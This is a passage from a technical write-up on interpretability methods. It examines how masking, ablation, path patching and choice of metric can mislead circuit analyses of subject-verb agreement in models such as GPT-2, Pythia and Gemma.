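| *Keys* hidden from | Logit difference, *are* minus *is* |
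|---|---|
| No position | +1.5 |
| The last position only | +0.5 |
| *To* only | +0.7 |
| Every later position | −0.3 |

Hiding *keys* from every later position shows that the model needs the subject. If *keys* is hidden only from the last position, the model still chooses *are*, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the subject. The French masks covered only the last position, so those results may understate how much the models need the noun.

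Masking a noun throughout comes close to deleting it. The model has to continue something like *the … to the cabinet*, without the noun's number, its meaning, or any sign that a noun was there. A large drop therefore shows that the model needs the word, but not which of this information it uses. Using both masks is more informative. If the narrower mask has little effect and masking throughout has a large one, the information probably travels indirectly.

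Path patching tests one route at a time. Ordinary patching replaces a head's output for the whole model, while path patching replaces it only where one later component reads it. Suppose that an earlier head writes the subject's number at *to*, and a later head carries it from there to *cabinet*. Let $x$ be the vector that the later head reads at *to*, $o$ the earlier head's output there, and $o'$ its output in the singular sentence. Because outputs add up in the residual stream, the experimenter can give the later head

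$$x' = x - o + o'$$

while every other component still receives $x$. The experimenter then inserts the later head's new output into the run and lets the remaining layers respond. If the preference shifts towards *is*, the number takes this route.

Ordinary patching can miss attention heads that contribute to a model's output. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 chooses *Mary* in sentences like *When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to*. Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second *John* and patched single heads, they found only one of the three. They concluded that finding the whole circuit took path patching and extensive manual inspection. The choice of which word to change also matters. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method revealed all three heads.

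Path patching involves too many possible routes to test them all. In the smallest GPT-2, a route from a head in the first layer to one in the last can pass through any one of twelve heads, or none, in each of the ten layers between. That makes 13¹⁰ routes, or about 138 billion, not counting feed-forward networks and word positions. Experimenters therefore test routes they already suspect are important.

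Testing two links separately and then joining them into a chain is also risky. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking, but the boulder does not save the hiker's life. Similarly, one head might copy the subject's number to the word *to*, and a later head might read *to* only because it signals a prepositional phrase. Each link would pass its own test, but the number would not reach the verb through them.

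### Unnatural states

Ablation and masking put a model in states it may never reach on its own, and the result can depend on the replacement value. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* compares three replacements for the output of an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M: zero, the head's average output, and its output on unrelated text. Zeroing the head sometimes raised the logit of the correct word even where the head had supported that word.

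The cause is layer normalisation, the rescaling step before the model computes its logits. This step divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and amplifies everything that is left. If the head contributed $c$ to the correct word's logit and its replacement contributes nothing, the logit changes by

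$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,c$$

If the correct word's logit is 20, a head contributes 0.3 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.4 − 0.306, or about +0.09. The correct word becomes slightly more likely even though the head was helping. Among the words where another head in the same layer mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% when the replacement came from unrelated text, 99% when it was the average, and 100% when it was zero.

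For agreement, using the logit difference limits this problem. Rescaling multiplies the difference between the logits of *are* and *is* by the same factor, here 1.02, so it can distort the size of an effect but cannot by itself change which verb has the higher logit.

An average of natural values can itself be unnatural. Mueller gives the example of a pair of neurons whose values always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, which the neurons never produce. Values taken from real sentences can also combine into a state that no sentence produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple case. Suppose that all natural vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin.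 Something similar may happen when an intervention makes one head encode a plural subject while the rest of the model still processes a singular one.

Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, including patching along trained directions, which Boguraev and colleagues used to transfer grammatical number between languages. A departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that normal sentences never use. The verb might then change as the experimenter predicted even though the model normally produces it another way. Grant and colleagues constructed small artificial examples of this. They also stress that finding a departure does not make a method's conclusions wrong, and that the harm depends on the claim. Showing that a direction can change the verb takes less evidence than showing that the model normally uses that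 direction.

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to train the intervention with an extra penalty on altered vectors that differ from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced these differences without making the intervention less accurate. However, it applies only to interventions that involve training, and they present it as a first step.

For whole heads, the usual remedy is to patch in activations from a minimal pair. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name in the GPT-2 task with adding random noise to it. On normal sentences, the name-copying heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention. When the names were swapped, the heads kept this pattern with the names' roles exchanged, but after noise they divided their attention between the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the outputs of the heads that direct their attention recovered the full logit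 difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss results from noise as illusory, and they recommend noise where no suitable swap exists. A swap needs a comparable word with the same number of tokens, and a word like *que* has no obvious partner.

Masking a word before the softmax puts the head in an unnatural state, because the softmax rescales the remaining weights. If the masked word had weight $a$, every other weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. For a weight of 0.98, typical of the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, the factor is 50, and the head then draws entirely on positions it normally ignores. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this, but the remaining weights then add up to only 0.02 and the head outputs almost nothing. Researchers can run both versions with little extra effort. If the results agree, the rescaling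 is probably not responsible for them.

### Compensation and redundancy

Later components can make up for part of what an experimenter removes. McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the predicted word's logit when everything else stays fixed, with its total effect, which also includes the response of all later layers. When they replaced the output of attention layers in the middle of the network, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

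*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* applies the same comparison to single heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation varies greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeds the head's own contribution.

Rescaling by layer normalisation accounts for part of the apparent repair, perhaps 30%. Another part arises because later components often counteract earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of *are*, and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

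Such opposition is common even without an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. GPT-2 does not show this pattern. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, whereas it would be close to 0 for unrelated vectors with as many dimensions. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They did not examine agreement, but removing a head from Gemma may well weaken a correction in the next layer too.

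GPT-2 has backup attention heads that start copying the right name when an experimenter removes the heads that normally do so. The experimenter can find the backup heads by removing the usual ones and repeating the search.

The hardest case is when two heads do the same work at the same time and either would be enough alone. Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if only one child had thrown, so a test that removes one cause at a time detects neither.

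For agreement, imagine two heads, A and B, that each send 1 to a later neuron if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. The neuron cannot go above 1, and without its signal the model prefers *is*:

$$LD = 3\,\min(A + B,\ 1) - 1$$

| Heads that send the plural signal | Neuron | Logit difference, *are* minus *is* |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | +2 |
| Only A | 1 | +2 |
| Only B | 1 | +2 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |

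With a plural subject, both heads send the signal. Zeroing either one leaves the difference at +2, so testing heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Zeroing both lowers the difference to −1, and the model predicts *is*.

Patching in the opposite direction solves the problem here. With a singular subject, neither head sends the signal, and inserting the plural output of either one raises the difference from −1 to +2. Mueller therefore recommends both removing a signal where it is present and inserting it where it is absent. Inserting a signal can also miss a head. If the neuron needed both heads, inserting only one would do nothing, even though removing either would destroy the preference for *are*. Separate results for the two directions could reveal such heads in the Pythia models in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*.

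Removing heads in groups also works, but the number of groups to test grows quickly with group size. The 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A search that needs fewer tests removes the most important head first, then the next most important, and so on. In the example above, this search could not identify a first head to remove, because no single removal changes anything.

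It is unclear how often this matters. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated two fully redundant causes in a large language model, and that the effects of components usually add up, so each can be measured. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* also defends circuit searches on the grounds that they only have to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate rarely changes the list. This defence doesn't cover borderline heads or cases of complete repair. Mueller also objects that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the results against the more redundant kinds, and cites evidence that syntactic agreement is one of them.

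### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even with perfect measurements, an experiment may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, returned 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The researchers found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical operations, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways.

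Larger networks allowed more explanations, with a median of 38 for two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 for five. Training one network on several functions reduced the number, which may mean the problem is smaller in language models, since they learn many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues accept that tiny networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

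A common pragmatic reply is that an explanation does not have to be the only one if it predicts what the model will do and allows people to control it. Such an explanation is enough for someone who wants to switch a verb from singular to plural, but it does not establish that the model uses grammar, because one valid circuit might take the verb's number from the subject and another from the noun before the preposition.

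Different circuits can also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic circuit search on five Pythia models, using a simple copying task in which they varied only how common the words were. The search returned different circuits for rare and common words, and also when it was repeated on words of the same frequency. Yet circuits found with one group of words worked about as well on the others, and a shared core accounted for nearly all of their performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave the same result in all five models.

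To check their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the method detected the difference. Their result therefore weakens any argument that two constructions must have separate mechanisms because a search finds different heads for them. It is better to test each construction's circuit on the other construction.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that some ways of testing a circuit can overstate its accuracy. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Africa's test of the twelve GPT-2 heads kept whole heads, so it used the more lenient method. Bayat Makou and colleagues' own analysis does not distinguish between word positions, which is a serious gap for studying agreement. A head that attends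 to the subject in one sentence and an attractor in another would count as the same component in both.

A circuit may also affect agreement without being specific to it. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), removing a circuit of whole components harms a task more than removing a random set of the same size, but the circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same feed-forward networks. Circuits of individual neurons are more specific to a task but vary more from one example to the next. Researchers therefore need to compare an agreement circuit with both a random set of the same size and the circuit for an unrelated task.

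### From the subject word to the rule

A model may depend on *keys* to predict *are* but still locate *keys* by its position rather than its grammatical role. Most of the test sentences used so far could not rule this out.

The collection of test sentences in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* includes some in which the first noun is not the subject of the tested verb, such as *The bankers knew the officer smiles*. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, on the same collection in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. The model was right in 89% of sentences of this kind, its lowest score on any agreement construction in the collection, compared with 96% to 99% when a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated subject and verb. It scored 98% on verbs inside relative clauses such as *The senators that the skater meets*,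 where the subject isn't the first noun either, so a pull towards the first noun may not explain the lower score. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy varies with the particular nouns, verbs and distractors, and that models may be too sensitive to word position.

A better design would independently vary the subject's position among the nouns, its distance from the verb, and whether each noun is singular or plural. In all five sentence beginnings below, the next verb should be *was*. The past-tense verbs *thought* and *liked* have the same form in the singular and plural, so only the nouns show number.

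| Beginning of the sentence | First noun predicts | Nearest noun predicts | Noun before the preposition predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The guard near the doctors* | *was* | *were* | *was* |
| *The doctors thought the guard* | *were* | *was* | no prediction |
| *The doctors thought the guard near the pilots* | *were* | *were* | *was* |
| *The doctors near the pilots thought the guard* | *were* | *was* | *were* |
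| *The guard that the doctors near the pilots liked* | *was* | *were* | *were* |

Each rule fails in at least two rows. Every noun should also appear equally often in the singular and the plural, in all combinations, so a sentence with three nouns has eight versions. A model that always chose the singular would then score 50%.

As in the proposed test of head 13-7 in Gemma, the experimenter would then change the number of one noun at a time. In the third row, only a change to *guard* should move a head's output along the number direction. If this holds wherever the subject appears in the sentence, the model has selected the right noun by the time the head produces its output. Patching earlier components in the same sentences could show where the selection happens.

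Masking experiments need a control that disrupts the model as much as the mask being tested. Sharma and colleagues compared hiding the important link with hiding a random one, but in their main bracket models an average link receives only about 1.3% of the attention, so hiding it changes the head's other weights very little. A fairer control would hide irrelevant words that match the subject in number of words, distance and total attention. Such a match may not exist when one word receives nearly all the attention, and the test then has to rely on patching.

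Finally, the experimenter should search for heads on some constructions and test them on others. The shortcut "take the first noun after *thought*, or the first noun of the sentence if there is no *thought*" is more elaborate, but it still gives the correct verb for every sentence in the table. It fails on a new construction such as *The doctors who thought the pilot slept*, where it predicts *was* but the correct verb is *were*. No set of sentences can rule out every shortcut, but each new construction that the same heads handle makes a shortcut less plausible.

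The main drawback is that such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so researchers have to generate them from templates, and Mueller advises against relying on heavily templated data. Models may also make more errors on these sentences, which leaves fewer correct predictions to explain.

### What the outcome measures leave out

Accuracy changes only when the model's preferred verb changes, so it could miss much of the effect of averaging head 13-7 in Pythia-1b. Probabilities can miss heads that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 before patching, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Patching a head known to oppose the correct name lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to pass their detection threshold. The logit difference revealed the head because it has no such lower limit.

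Measuring effects as ratios of probabilities can make components appear to amplify each other's effects when their effects on the logits only add up. Suppose that, on one prompt, many neurons each shift the logit difference slightly, for a total shift of 4. On the ratio scale, their separate effects also sum to about 4, but their joint effect is $e^4 - 1$, or about 54. Much of the gap that Vig and colleagues found between the separate and joint effects of GPT-2's neurons could therefore come from the scale. Repeating the comparison with logit differences would show how much of the gap remains.

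The choice of verbs matters too. Newman and colleagues illustrate this with a model that correctly prefers *are* to *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*, but wrongly prefers *exists* to *exist*. A test that includes only *is* and *are* gives it a perfect score. Newman and colleagues propose two alternatives. One averages accuracy over a long list of verbs, which gives 0.5 here. The other is the share of probability that goes to correct forms. If $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the correct and incorrect forms of a verb, it is

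$$\frac{\sum_v P(v_+)}{\sum_v \big(P(v_+) + P(v_-)\big)}$$

In the example this share is 0.7, so the model would still produce a correct form most of the time.

A model's agreement score can vary considerably with the choice and weighting of verbs. For sentences like *The bankers knew the officer smiles*, a large BERT scored 0.86 on the few verbs usually tested, 0.60 when all verbs on a longer list counted equally, and 0.92 when scored by the share of probability it gave to correct verb forms. The model was therefore much less reliable on unlikely verbs than on those it would normally use. The low score is evidence against a general rule that applies to any verb, but only weak evidence against the model's ability to write correct sentences. Similarly, an intervention tested only on *is* and *are* may reveal a mechanism for common verbs that does not extend to others.

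All three scores compare correct forms with incorrect ones, so they don't change if an intervention makes every listed verb less likely by the same factor. Both forms of the participle became far less likely in the French example where the mask hid *que*. The denominator of the formula above is the total probability of the listed verbs, and reporting it before and after an intervention would reveal such a drop. Many verbs have to be dropped from the longer list, because a fair comparison between models requires both forms of a verb to be single tokens. This left Newman and colleagues with between 980 and 1,265 of their 3,562 verbs, depending on the model.

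The table matches each intervention with the claim that a clear effect can support and the main false result to check for.

| Intervention | Claim that a clear effect supports | Main false result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking a word at the last position | The prediction depends on reading this word directly | The word seems unnecessary because other words carry copies |
| Masking a word at all later positions | The model needs this word | The loss of the whole word passes for a loss of number |
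| Replacing attention weights | Where the head reads from affects the verb | The head seems irrelevant because its value vectors carry the number, as probably happened in GPT-2 |
| Zeroing a word's value vector | The word contributes to the layer's output | A large change in the vector passes for an effect on the verb |
| Ablating a head | The model's choice depends on this head | The head seems unimportant because other components compensate |
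| Patching a head's output | The head carries information that differs between the two sentences | A head that finds the subject goes unnoticed because it works the same way in both |
| Patching along a trained direction | Changing this direction can change the verb | The change activates a pathway that the model does not normally use |
| Path patching | The information takes this route | The route seems to be the only one because nobody tested the others |
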